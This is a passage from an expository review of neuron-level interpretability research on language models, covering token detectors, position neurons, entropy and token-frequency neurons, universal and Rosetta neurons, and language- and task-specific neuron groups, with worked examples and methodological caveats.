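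A single neuron seldom determines what its layer contributes. A typical input activated 10–50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the token that the layer raised most was not the top token of any of its neurons. This can happen because the neurons' effects add together. If one neuron raises "dog" by 3 and "cat" by 2, and another raises "car" by 3 and "cat" by 2, then "cat" rises most, by 4, though it is neither neuron's top token. When a neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was a very common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases.

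### Token detectors and neurons that never fired

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, which makes a neuron's output exactly zero when it isn't firing, so the researchers did not have to choose a threshold for firing.

Many neurons were "dead", meaning that they never fired in a sample of more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, code, mathematics, legal documents and other text. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons were dead. The dead neurons were in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. Some may respond to something too rare to appear in the sample. A neuron for a phrase that occurs once in a billion tokens would have only about a 2% chance of firing in 20 million.

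Voita and colleagues suspect that early layers deal mainly with words and short phrases, which are limited in number, so a large model can reserve neurons for particular words or phrases. Later layers deal with finer shades of meaning, which are too numerous for each to have its own neuron.

The living neurons in the early layers fit this explanation. The researchers counted a neuron as a token detector if it fired on at least 95% of the occurrences of one to five tokens, and those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its firing. The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its neurons. A detector usually covers variants of one word, such as "school", "School", "schools" and "schooling". The researchers also found neurons that specialise in sequences of two or three tokens.

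Each layer mostly has detectors for tokens that the layers below it do not cover, so the detectors in different layers appear to complement each other. No layer of the largest model has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers cover over 10,000, roughly a fifth of the vocabulary. Two neurons in the same layer can still detect the same word.

The output vector of the neuron for "school" raises "girl", "boy" and "district", which fits the key-value description. More surprisingly, the tokens it lowers most are "School", "schools" and other forms of the same word. A neuron for "weather" similarly raises "patterns" and "conditions" and lowers "weather". This makes sense because the residual stream starts with the current token's vector and has to end with one that predicts the next token. The word after "school" is rarely "school" again, so removing "school" from the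 stream helps the model predict what follows.

Over 80% of the token detectors have output vectors that point away from their own trigger tokens. About half would if the directions were random, so the tendency is clear, but it could be weak in many neurons. Voita and colleagues calculated the effect from the weights and did not ablate the neurons, so they don't show how much the model's predictions depend on it.

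The family's 350-million-parameter model had no dead neurons, and its neurons were far less specialised. Unlike the others, it normalises the stream after each attention and MLP layer instead of before. Such a seemingly minor design choice can evidently change what researchers find in single neurons.

### Neurons that fire by position

Some OPT neurons fire according to a token's position in the text, regardless of which token it is. To find them, Voita and colleagues measured how much information a token's position gives about whether a neuron fires, using 2,048-token stretches of Wikipedia, mathematics and code. If a neuron switches on and off at the same positions in all three, the content is unlikely to be the reason.

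The second layer of the 125-million-parameter model has ten neurons that switch on and off at regular intervals. Their patterns are nearly the same except for a shift, and together they cover the whole range of positions. A smaller made-up example shows what such a set can do. Three neurons each fire for half of a six-position cycle, each starting one position later than the one before:

| Position in the cycle | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
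|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | on | on | on | off | off | off |
| Neuron B | off | on | on | on | off | off |
| Neuron C | off | off | on | on | on | off |

Each position produces a different combination, so three neurons distinguish six positions. Without C, positions 1 and 2 would produce the same combination, as would 4 and 5. The neurons encode position jointly, and none of them identifies it alone. Voita and colleagues likewise conclude that none of the ten real neurons is redundant, though they base this on where the neurons fire and not on ablation. The cycle alone doesn't show which repetition a position belongs to, but other neurons, which fire only before or after a certain position, can supply that information.

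Models with 6.7 billion parameters or more had few or no regularly switching neurons and relied on broader patterns. In small models trained for the study, regular switching appeared only in a long run of 300,000 batches, not after 50,000 or 150,000. A model without a built-in position signal also developed position neurons, but none that switched regularly.

Position neurons don't fit the key-value description well. They match no pattern in the text, and their output vectors don't seem to favour any meaningful set of next words.

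### Phrases that no single neuron marks

Recordings of one neuron at a time miss joint codes. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for them with probes, simple classifiers that use a network's activations to predict whether the input has some property. They allowed each probe at most $k$ neurons:

$$\text{score} = b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i a_i, \qquad |S| \le k$$

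Here $S$ is the chosen set of neurons, $a_i$ are their activations, and $w_i$ and $b$ are numbers learned from labelled examples. The probe outputs "yes" when the score is above zero. If a probe with $k = 1$ works well, one neuron is enough to detect the property in that dataset. If detection requires $k = 3$, the information may be spread over several neurons.

Choosing $S$ is hard because a layer of 4,096 neurons has about 11 billion sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues first shortlisted the neurons whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the property. For small $k$, they could then find the best set exactly. For larger $k$, they trained a probe on many neurons, dropped those with the smallest weights, and trained again.

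They applied the method to seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, an open model family from the research group EleutherAI. One experiment tested 21 two-word phrases whose meaning differs from that of the separate words, such as "social security". The negative examples contained only one of the two words, such as "social" followed by a different word.

Many single neurons passed this test almost perfectly. But on a much wider range of text, the same neurons also fired for many unrelated phrases. One neuron that seemed to detect "prime factors" also fired on "International Coven", and 16 of its 20 strongest activations in 10 billion tokens were on fragments of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

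Three neurons in one layer of the 1-billion-parameter model together detected the phrase "social security". Each fired on the phrase and mostly stayed inactive when only one of the two words was present, but each also fired on other phrases, sometimes more strongly. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination in the data.

Suppose that three neurons each have an activation of 2 on "social security" and 3 on one unrelated phrase, which is different for each neuron. No threshold on a single neuron can pick out "social security", because the neuron responds more strongly to its unrelated phrase. But the three activations sum to 6 for "social security" and only 3 for each unrelated phrase, so a threshold of 5 on the sum separates them. Phrases suit this kind of superposition because only one two-word phrase can end at a given position,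 so two phrases never activate the same neurons there at once.

A probe that needs several neurons doesn't prove superposition, however. A probe for "athlete" might need three neurons because one fires for footballers, one for baseball players and one for basketball players. Most athletes would then activate only one of them, whereas the "social security" neurons fire together. "Living female football player" is harder to classify, because separate neurons for "living", "female" and "football" would also fire together. The probe alone can't settle either case, and Gurnee and colleagues did not show that later layers add up the three activations as the probe does.

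### Neurons for French and for code

Some middle-layer neurons seem to be dedicated to a single context. Probing revealed neurons that fire on nearly every token of French text, Go code or US patent documents, and on little else. These neurons may help the model distinguish between uses of the same token. For instance, "return" occurs in many programming languages, but one neuron fires on it only in Go.

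Gurnee and colleagues ablated the French neuron in the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, by setting it to zero. This raised the loss on French text by 8% and barely affected other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000 neurons, removing one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 0.2%. The larger model may have other neurons that can take over, or it may use separate neurons for finer features of French.

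The researchers had to correct several labels after looking beyond the probing data. Their neurons for athletes in particular sports also fired on other words about those sports, and the hockey neuron responded mainly to text about Canada. A neuron for titles of scientific papers had an F1 score above 0.95, which means it picked out most of the titles in the test data and few other examples. But titles accounted for less than half of the neuron's activity, and the rest came from section headings. The test data contained so few headings that the neuron's response to them barely affected the score.

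### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

A neuron that appears in models trained from different random starting weights is less likely to be an accident of one network. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 Medium models that differed only in their random starting weights. They ran all five on 100 million tokens and, for each neuron in the first model, found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated most with its own.

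With tens of thousands of candidates, some correlation will be high by luck. The researchers therefore repeated the search on random mixtures of each layer's neurons and calculated

$$\text{excess} = \text{average best correlation with real neurons} - \text{average best correlation with mixtures}$$

A neuron with an average best match of 0.8 and a baseline of 0.2 has an excess of 0.6. They called neurons with an excess above 0.5 "universal". Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium qualified, or about 1.3%. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in GPT-2 Small. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M have the same number of neurons. The cutoff is arbitrary, so the figures are more useful for comparing models than for counting meaningful neurons.

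Most of the universal neurons have clear descriptions. Those in the largest group each fire on one word or part of a word, and are mainly in the first two layers. Eighteen of the 26 letters have a neuron that fires most strongly on the letter by itself and less strongly on tokens that begin with it. Other universal neurons respond to the previous token, such as a comma, or to a position, a grammatical form or a topic. The early position neurons resemble those in OPT.

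Near the end of the network, a neuron's output vector is often its easiest part to interpret. From about the middle of GPT-2 Medium, more and more neurons raise the probability of a coherent set of tokens, such as years. In the last layers, neurons that lower the probability of such a set become much more common. Oddly, a neuron that lowers the probability of years fires more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it fires when a year is plausible but uncertain. Other neurons raise the probability of years at the same time, and the sum of their effects could be a better estimate than any one neuron's. They did not test this explanation directly.

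Many universal neurons seem to have duplicates within the same model. For example, GPT-2 Medium has 105 that fire on the marker at the beginning of a text. But few of these apparent duplicates have nearly identical weights, so neurons that respond similarly to common inputs may respond differently to rare ones.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and became more common, and over 80% of those present at one stage were still universal at the next. Ablating them significantly raised the loss and the KL divergence from the intact model. Those in the first layer had an especially large effect on the predictions.

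### Opposed pairs and an attention switch

A neuron can also affect a prediction without directly raising or lowering the probability of particular words. One neuron in layer 4 of GPT-2 Medium acts on an attention head in the next layer. Attention heads are parallel units that move information between positions. When the neuron fires, the head attends more to the first token. The head has a fixed total of attention to distribute, and it gets very little output from the first token, so this nearly switches the head off. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the neuron's contribution to the head's input, the head attended less to the first token and its output grew.

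Researchers found another unusual neuron by looking for large output vectors. Training penalises large weights, so a network should keep them only where they are useful. Neuron 945 in the last layer has the 15th-largest weights in GPT-2 Medium, yet no other neuron in the model has a more uniform effect on the logits. Because it shifts every logit by nearly the same amount, its direct effect on the output probabilities is close to zero.

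Fixing this neuron at higher values made the predictions less certain but hardly changed the ranking of the tokens. Its output vector is almost opposite to that of a neuron one layer earlier, with a cosine of −0.886, where −1 means exactly opposite. Raising the earlier neuron's value made the predictions more certain. GPT-2 uses a smooth version of ReLU that hardly goes below zero, so one neuron can push strongly in only one direction. That may be one reason the model has two neurons for adjusting certainty.

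### How a neuron lowers confidence

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how such "entropy neurons" work. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is zero if one token has all the probability and highest if all tokens are equally likely.

The explanation depends on a step between the residual stream and the logits. Before the final layer scores the tokens, the model subtracts the average of the stream's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation (sd):

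$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \text{mean}(x)}{\text{sd}(x)}, \qquad \text{logit}_w = e_w \cdot \text{LN}(x)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream and $e_w$ is the vector that scores token $w$. Models also learn some constants in this step, which can be absorbed into the token vectors.

Suppose a stream has four coordinates, $x = (1, -1, 1, -1)$, and three tokens A, B and C have the vectors (3, 0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0). The stream has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the logits are 3, 1 and 0. All three token vectors are zero in the last two coordinates.

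Now an entropy neuron fires and adds (0, 0, 6, −6), making the stream (1, −1, 7, −7). The part that the tokens use hasn't changed, but the standard deviation has risen to 5. The model therefore divides everything by 5, and the logits shrink to 0.6, 0.2 and 0. Token A is still the most likely, but its probability falls from 84% to 45%.

To confirm that a neuron works this way, researchers can ablate it twice. The first time, they let the model recalculate the standard deviation as usual. The second time, they freeze it at the value it had while the neuron was active:

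| Run | Divisor | Logits of A, B, C | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neuron active | 5 | 0.6, 0.2, 0 | 45%, 30%, 25% | 1.07 |
| neuron ablated | 1 | 3, 1, 0 | 84%, 11%, 4% | 0.52 |
| neuron ablated, divisor frozen | 5 | 0.6, 0.2, 0 | 45%, 30%, 25% | 1.07 |

In this example, freezing the divisor removes the whole effect, so the neuron acts only through normalisation. An ordinary neuron that raises one token's score would still have an effect in the third row.

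Stolfo and colleagues did this for six entropy neurons and 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, ablating each neuron by holding it at its average. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for the random neurons, but it removed much of the entropy neurons' effect. Normalisation accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma, so entropy neurons in those two models must also work in some other way.

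GPT-2 Small also has a counterpart to the unused coordinates in the example. About 12 directions in its 768-dimensional stream have almost no influence on any logit, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions. Many of the studies above examine a neuron by listing the tokens it raises or lowers. This method has a serious gap, because it would make an entropy neuron appear to do nothing.

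### When lower confidence helps

Language models are usually scored by their loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct token. Lower confidence raises the loss when the model is right and reduces it when the model is wrong. In the example, the neuron raises the loss from 0.17 to 0.80 if A is correct, but lowers it from 3.17 to 1.40 if C is correct. If the answer is always either A or C, the neuron reduces the average loss whenever A is wrong more than about 26% of the time.

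On real text, neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small slightly increases the loss on correct predictions but prevents some very large losses on confident mistakes. In one passage, the model was wrongly confident that "otherapy" would follow the fragment "Mes", and the neuron's activity limited the loss.

Repeated text makes a model especially confident, because it can predict the next token by copying what came last time. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sequences of 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. During the repetition, they capped neuron 2378's activation at its average from the first half. This lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the model much less confident.

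The signal seems to come from induction heads, which are attention heads that find the earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. Disabling one of these heads considerably reduced the neuron's activation. Disabling either of two others alone made little difference, but disabling all three reduced the activation further, almost to its level before the repetition.

### Token-frequency neurons

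When a model is unsure, predicting each token in proportion to its frequency in the training text is a better fallback than making all tokens equally likely, because some are far more common than others. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in Pythia-410M that affect the loss largely through a direction that adjusts each logit according to the logarithm of the token's frequency.

If such a neuron adds $c \log f_w$ to the logit of token $w$, where $f_w$ is its frequency, the new probabilities are proportional to

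$$p_w \cdot f_w^{\,c}$$

With $c = 0.5$, a token that is 100 times as common as another gains a factor of 10 in probability relative to it. A token-frequency neuron can change which token comes first because it writes directly to the logits, whereas an entropy neuron acting through normalisation divides all logits by the same number, which keeps their order.

To test this, the researchers ablated each neuron and then restored the part of the logits along the frequency direction. For five selected neurons, this removed a substantial part of the ablation's effect on the loss. Freezing the divisor is the same kind of test, but it blocks a different route from the neuron to the loss.

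One of these neurons lowers the scores of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. This moves the predictions closer to the token frequencies in the training text, because the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than they occur. For example, if "the" makes up 5% of a text and the model gives it a probability of 8%, lowering its score brings the prediction closer to the true frequency.

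Both groups are in the last layer, where their effects are easiest to trace. Stolfo and colleagues expect other parts of the model to regulate confidence too, and note that entropy and distance from token frequencies measure it only roughly.

### Shared neurons in larger models

Gurnee and colleagues compared only small models, so they couldn't tell whether neurons shared between models become rarer as models grow. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) compared models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5 families. These families differ in design and training data, which makes matching neurons harder to find than among five copies of GPT-2.

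Rosetta neurons are units that different models share. To find them, researchers ran two models of similar size on about 10 million tokens and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other. They counted a pair only if each neuron was more strongly correlated with the other than with any other neuron in the other's model.

The number of Rosetta neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons $N$, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has only about 10 times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls to about a fifth. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend, so having more neurons to choose from does not by itself explain the growth. Matching each neuron with only one partner may lower the count, because when several near-duplicates in one model resemble a single neuron in the other,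 only one of them can qualify.

Dravid and colleagues explain the exponent with a model of limited capacity. They rank features by importance and assume that the feature at rank $r$ has importance $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$. Each feature gets an amount $s_r$ of isolation, which measures how far one neuron represents it without mixing in others. The network maximises

$$\sum_r r^{-\beta} \log(1 + s_r) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

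where $\kappa$ is a constant. At the best allocation, a little more isolation is worth the same for every feature that has any, which gives $1 + s_r = (r_0/r)^{\beta}$ up to a cutoff rank $r_0$. Features beyond the cutoff get none. The total isolation then grows in proportion to $r_0^{\beta}$, so the cutoff grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, more slowly than the number of neurons. An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to $\beta \approx 1.7$.

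Adjusting $\beta$ lets the formula fit any exponent below 1, so the fit alone is weak support. But the model also predicts that features already below the cutoff become more isolated as networks grow, which the researchers tested in Pythia models. In the larger ones, the output vectors of Rosetta neurons aligned more sharply with a few tokens, while those of other neurons showed little such preference at any size. Rosetta neurons in the larger models also fired more often on code and mathematics, although all the Pythia models had trained on the same mixture of text.

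The researchers used one Rosetta neuron's activations to pick JavaScript functions from a collection in several programming languages, with an F1 score of 0.98. Another neuron that fired on JavaScript but was not shared between models scored only 0.09. When they trained GPT-2 further on the functions selected by the Rosetta neuron, the model predicted new JavaScript almost as well as after training on the correctly labelled functions. However, the experiment compared only one hand-picked neuron of each kind.

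A neuron can have a clear job but no match in another network, because the other network may divide up that job differently. The falling share of Rosetta neurons may therefore be compatible with Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Sharp alignment with a few tokens is also a poor test for neurons that act through later layers or through normalisation. An entropy neuron, for example, favours almost no token, yet its effect on confidence is one of the best understood in GPT-2.

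## Neuron groups for different languages and different kinds of task

Removing a single French neuron barely affected a large Pythia model, which probably spreads its French over many neurons. Researchers have to record and ablate whole groups of neurons to find out what such a model needs for French or arithmetic.

### The entropy of firing rates

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a method that later studies still use as their baseline. They gave several language models, mainly Meta's LLaMA-2 and the multilingual model BLOOM, 100 million tokens of Wikipedia in each of up to seven languages. For each neuron and each language $k$, they recorded the firing rate $p_k$, the share of tokens on which the neuron's activation is above zero. They then divided the rates by their sum and calculated the entropy of the result:

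$$q_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k$$

Low entropy means the neuron fires mostly in one or two languages. For example, firing rates of 0.30, 0.03 and 0.03 in three languages become shares of 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08, with an entropy of about 0.57 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Equal rates would give 1.10 nats, the maximum for three languages.

Rates of 0.0030, 0.0003 and 0.0003 give the same entropy, although such a neuron hardly ever fires. Tang and colleagues therefore required a neuron's rate to pass a threshold in at least one language. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of all rates, which was 0.515 in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, so the neuron with a rate of 0.30 would not have qualified either. They selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. Because they chose this share themselves, it doesn't measure how much of the network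 is language-specific. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) uses the same measure and warns that it depends heavily on such thresholds.

A neuron can also have low entropy without being specific to one language. If it fires equally often in two of seven languages and never in the others, its entropy is 0.69, far below the maximum of 1.95. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that the method counts such a neuron as specific to both languages. In LLaMA-2 70B, the method selects about 23,000 neurons, but the totals for the seven languages add up to 34,527, so each neuron is assigned to 1.5 languages on average. English has only 836 neurons, while each of the other languages has roughly 5,000 to 6,200.

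Most of these neurons are near the beginning or the end of the network. The second of the model's 80 layers has about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and the last four have over 1,000 each. Tang and colleagues also compared the model's internal vectors for translations of the same text and found them most alike in the middle layers. They suggest that early layers convert each language into a shared representation and late layers convert it back into the words of a particular language.

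### Spanish neurons that French needs

Setting one language's neurons to zero mainly raised the loss on that language, in LLaMA-2 and several other models. The effect was less selective when the models had to write answers. Tang and colleagues asked LLaMA-2 70B questions in each language and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 10:

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese | French | Spanish | Japanese |
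|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 2.86 |
| random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 2.99 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.31 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 2.56 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 3.69 | 3.07 | 1.84 |

Removing random neurons did little harm, so the choice of neurons matters. Removing the Spanish neurons lowered the Spanish score by 1.50 points and the French score by 1.62, so these neurons are necessary for good Spanish answers but not specific to Spanish. Removing the Chinese neurons also affects Japanese, and vice versa, and the two groups share about a quarter of their neurons.

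Without its neurons for Simplified Chinese, the model answered a question about climbing Mount Everest in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English, though the answer kept at least some of its content. Raising the activations of a language's neurons to their average for that language made the model more likely to answer in it. For Indonesian, the share of answers in the right language rose from 40% to 99%.

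### Language or script

The Traditional characters raise the possibility that some of these neurons respond to a writing system more than to a language. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* by converting sentences in Hindi, Chinese and other languages to Latin letters, keeping the words and their order the same. They selected language-specific neurons separately for each version and compared the two sets using the Jaccard index, another name for the intersection over union (IoU) used for the scene classifier.

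In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between the sets of neurons for the original and Latin-script versions was typically below 0.3, and the Latin-script sets had almost no overlap with those for English. Shuffling the words within each sentence, which preserves the script but destroys the grammar, changed the sets much less. Many "Hindi neurons" are therefore better described as neurons for Hindi in its usual script. The overlap was also small in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters that handled the Latin-script versions better, so poor comprehension is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

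### Comparing whole distributions

A firing rate measures only how often a neuron's activation is above zero. Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 1 and 2 on French text and between 0 and 1 on everything else. It fires on every token in every language, so its entropy is as high as possible, yet you can always tell from its activation whether the text is French. The rate also doesn't capture differences between languages when all the activations are negative.

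*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full distributions instead. If $f_k(v)$ is the density of a neuron's activation $v$ in language $k$, the overlap between two languages is

$$S_{kl} = \int \min\big(f_k(v),\, f_l(v)\big)\, dv$$

which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for fully separate ones. The method then divides the languages into two clusters, choosing the split for which the largest overlap between a language in one cluster and a language in the other is as small as possible. For example, suppose the overlap is 0.8 for French and Spanish, 0.2 for French and English, and 0.3 for Spanish and English. Separating English from the other two leaves a largest overlap of 0.3, while either of the other splits leaves 0.8.

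The smaller cluster becomes the neuron's set of languages. The method keeps the neuron only if this largest overlap is among the lowest 1%. This separates neurons for one language from those that several languages share.

The researchers compared the two methods on Llama-3.1-8B, where the older one selected 4,587 neurons and the new one selected 2,972 for single languages. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average over the other languages. Averaged over the seven languages, the increase in loss per neuron was 4.9 times as large with the new method. But the replacement value matters a great deal, as the results for three languages show:

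| Language and method | Neurons | Rise in loss, neurons set to zero | Rise in loss, neurons set to other languages' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, firing rates | 61 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| English, distributions | 188 | 0.011 | 1.466 |
| French, firing rates | 822 | 0.121 | 0.141 |
| French, distributions | 780 | 0.297 | 1.208 |
| Chinese, firing rates | 715 | 0.280 | 0.332 |
| Chinese, distributions | 27 | 0.006 | 0.009 |

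If we repeat the per-neuron calculation with the figures for zero ablation, the advantage falls from 4.9 to about 2.4.

The English neurons have an average activation of 0.05 on English text and 0.69 on text in other languages, so most of them would be better described as "not English" neurons. The method labels them "English" because English is the smaller cluster. Setting them to zero on English text has little effect because they are already close to zero. Setting them to 0.69 falsely signals to the rest of the network that the text is in another language. The neurons can therefore disrupt the processing of English even if it doesn't depend on their activity. The French result is harder to explain, because the French neurons average close to zero on text in other languages.

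As a control, the researchers moved random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. This raised the loss by only 0.013 on average, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons, so the size of the change alone can't explain the damage.

Chinese shares 93% of its neurons with other languages, most often with Japanese alone, which leaves only 27 of its own. Replacing the activations of the 232 neurons in the Chinese–Japanese group raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. The two languages share many characters, so this group may partly reflect script.

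The new method has another advantage in gated MLPs, where a neuron's activation is the product of two factors. Both methods normally record only the first factor. The full product is positive on about half of all tokens in every language, so its firing rate barely distinguishes between languages. When neurons were selected by the full product, the older method lost 74–86% of its selectivity (the ratio of damage in the target languages to damage in the others), while the new method lost 29–50%.

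### Forty-six tasks and attribution patching

Languages are easy to tell apart in a recording because their tokens differ. Kinds of reasoning are harder to separate, since a sum and a question about someone's feelings can both be in ordinary English. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for separate groups in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks from four domains, each of which neuroscientists associate with a different network in the human brain:

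- Language: eight tasks, such as choosing "is" or "are".
- Formal reasoning: 20 tasks in arithmetic, logic and computer code.
- Physical reasoning: nine tasks, such as judging whether an object floats.
- Social reasoning: nine tasks, such as inferring how someone feels.

Each task has pairs of problems with a small difference that changes the answer. "The keys on the table" requires "are", while "The key on the table" requires "is". To find the neurons behind the choice, Han and colleagues used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of replacing a neuron's activation on one problem with its activation on the other:

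$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(a_i^{\text{original}} - a_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_i}$$

Here $s$ is the logit of the original problem's answer minus the logit of the alternative one. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", with a gradient of 0.4. Its attribution is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron with an activation of 3 on both sentences gets an attribution of zero, even if the model couldn't choose a verb without it. The method finds neurons that help distinguish the two problems but misses those that respond equally to both. Han and colleagues also applied it only at the last token before the answer, so it misses neurons that contribute at earlier positions.

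For each task, they took the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model) and calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of tasks. The index averaged 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% between domains. For two sets of 2,000 neurons, these averages correspond to about 457 shared neurons within a domain and 117 between domains. Two random sets of that size from two million neurons would share about two. Tasks in different domains therefore overlap much less than tasks in the same domain, but still far more than expected by chance.

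### Swapping activations between problems

To test whether a group of neurons found for one task matters for others, Han and colleagues changed its activations while the model did a different task. For example, while the model solved 86 + 15, they gave the neurons found for verb agreement the activations those neurons would have for 86 + 16. If these neurons help the model distinguish the two sums, the swap should push it towards the wrong answer.

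| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Over all pairs of tasks, the swap lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 points between them. Formal reasoning dominates the first figure because its 20 tasks account for about two thirds of the pairs within domains. If each domain had equal weight, the within-domain average would be about 19 points. For social reasoning, the difference in accuracy loss between the two kinds of swap was not statistically significant, although the neurons for its tasks overlapped significantly more with one another than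 with those for other domains.

Many of the formal tasks are closely related, such as the same kind of sum in digits and in words, and models may reuse neurons for adding numbers across such tasks. Three of the eight language tasks also test the same thing, whether a noun agrees with "this" or "these". *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared circuits for five tasks about linguistic form and five about language use. It found no especially high overlap among the circuits for the form tasks, though those circuits were more alike in which tasks they could perform. The choice of tasks could partly explain why the two studies differ.

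### Earlier searches for reasoning neurons

Han and colleagues cite a 2025 study by AlKhamissi, Tuckute and others that borrowed the "localizer" from brain imaging. A localizer compares activity in a condition that requires an ability with activity in one that requires it less or not at all. The study found units that language tasks depended on, but its results for reasoning were mixed.

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed this up with 11 language models and five models that also process images. To locate theory of mind, the ability to reason about other people's beliefs, they compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. For mathematics, they compared hard sums with easy ones. They set the most active 1% of units to zero. This did not lower accuracy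 significantly more than removing random units or the least active ones. On one mathematics benchmark, removing the least active units did more harm. Removing the mathematics units affected the theory-of-mind tasks more than removing the theory-of-mind units did.

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) also found units that responded selectively: for language, for difficult arithmetic and for theory of mind. The difference in response was about 1.39 standard deviations for language but only 0.15 for theory of mind. Han and colleagues note that the study did not test whether the groups overlap or how they affect performance.

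Attribution patching may have worked better because it measures whether the output depends on a neuron, while a localizer measures only the neuron's activity. But the comparison with Jamaa and colleagues doesn't show whether this is the reason, because they recorded the outputs of whole transformer blocks instead of MLP neurons and used different tasks, a different replacement value and mostly different models.

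### From separate groups to separate functions

The separation between domains depends strongly on how many neurons count as important. Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with larger and smaller sets:

| Neurons selected per task | Overlap within domain | Overlap between domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
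| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

Larger sets overlap more by chance, but two random sets with 5% of the neurons each would overlap by only about 2.6%, so most of the overlap at that level is not due to chance. In Qwen2.5-32B, swapping the top 5% lowered performance by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 between them. The strongest neurons are fairly specific to a domain, much more so than the weaker ones.

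Shared wording could also explain the overlap. Seven of the physical tasks use the same template with two solved examples, and physical tasks tend to mention objects while social ones tend to mention people. To check this, Han and colleagues also grouped the tasks by prompt similarity. They scored how well each grouping matched the four domains, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the match expected by chance. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78. The best of the four measures of prompt similarity, which compares the meanings of sentences, scored 0.39, and the other three scored 0.36 or less.

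Belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after they adjusted for prompt similarity. However, its coefficient was only 0.14 when they adjusted for similarity in sentence meaning, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the other similarity measures, so similar meaning could account for much of the pattern. These checks also don't adjust for similarity between the answers. Most arithmetic tasks require a number, so a neuron that helps the model choose between numbers could be used in many of them without doing any arithmetic.

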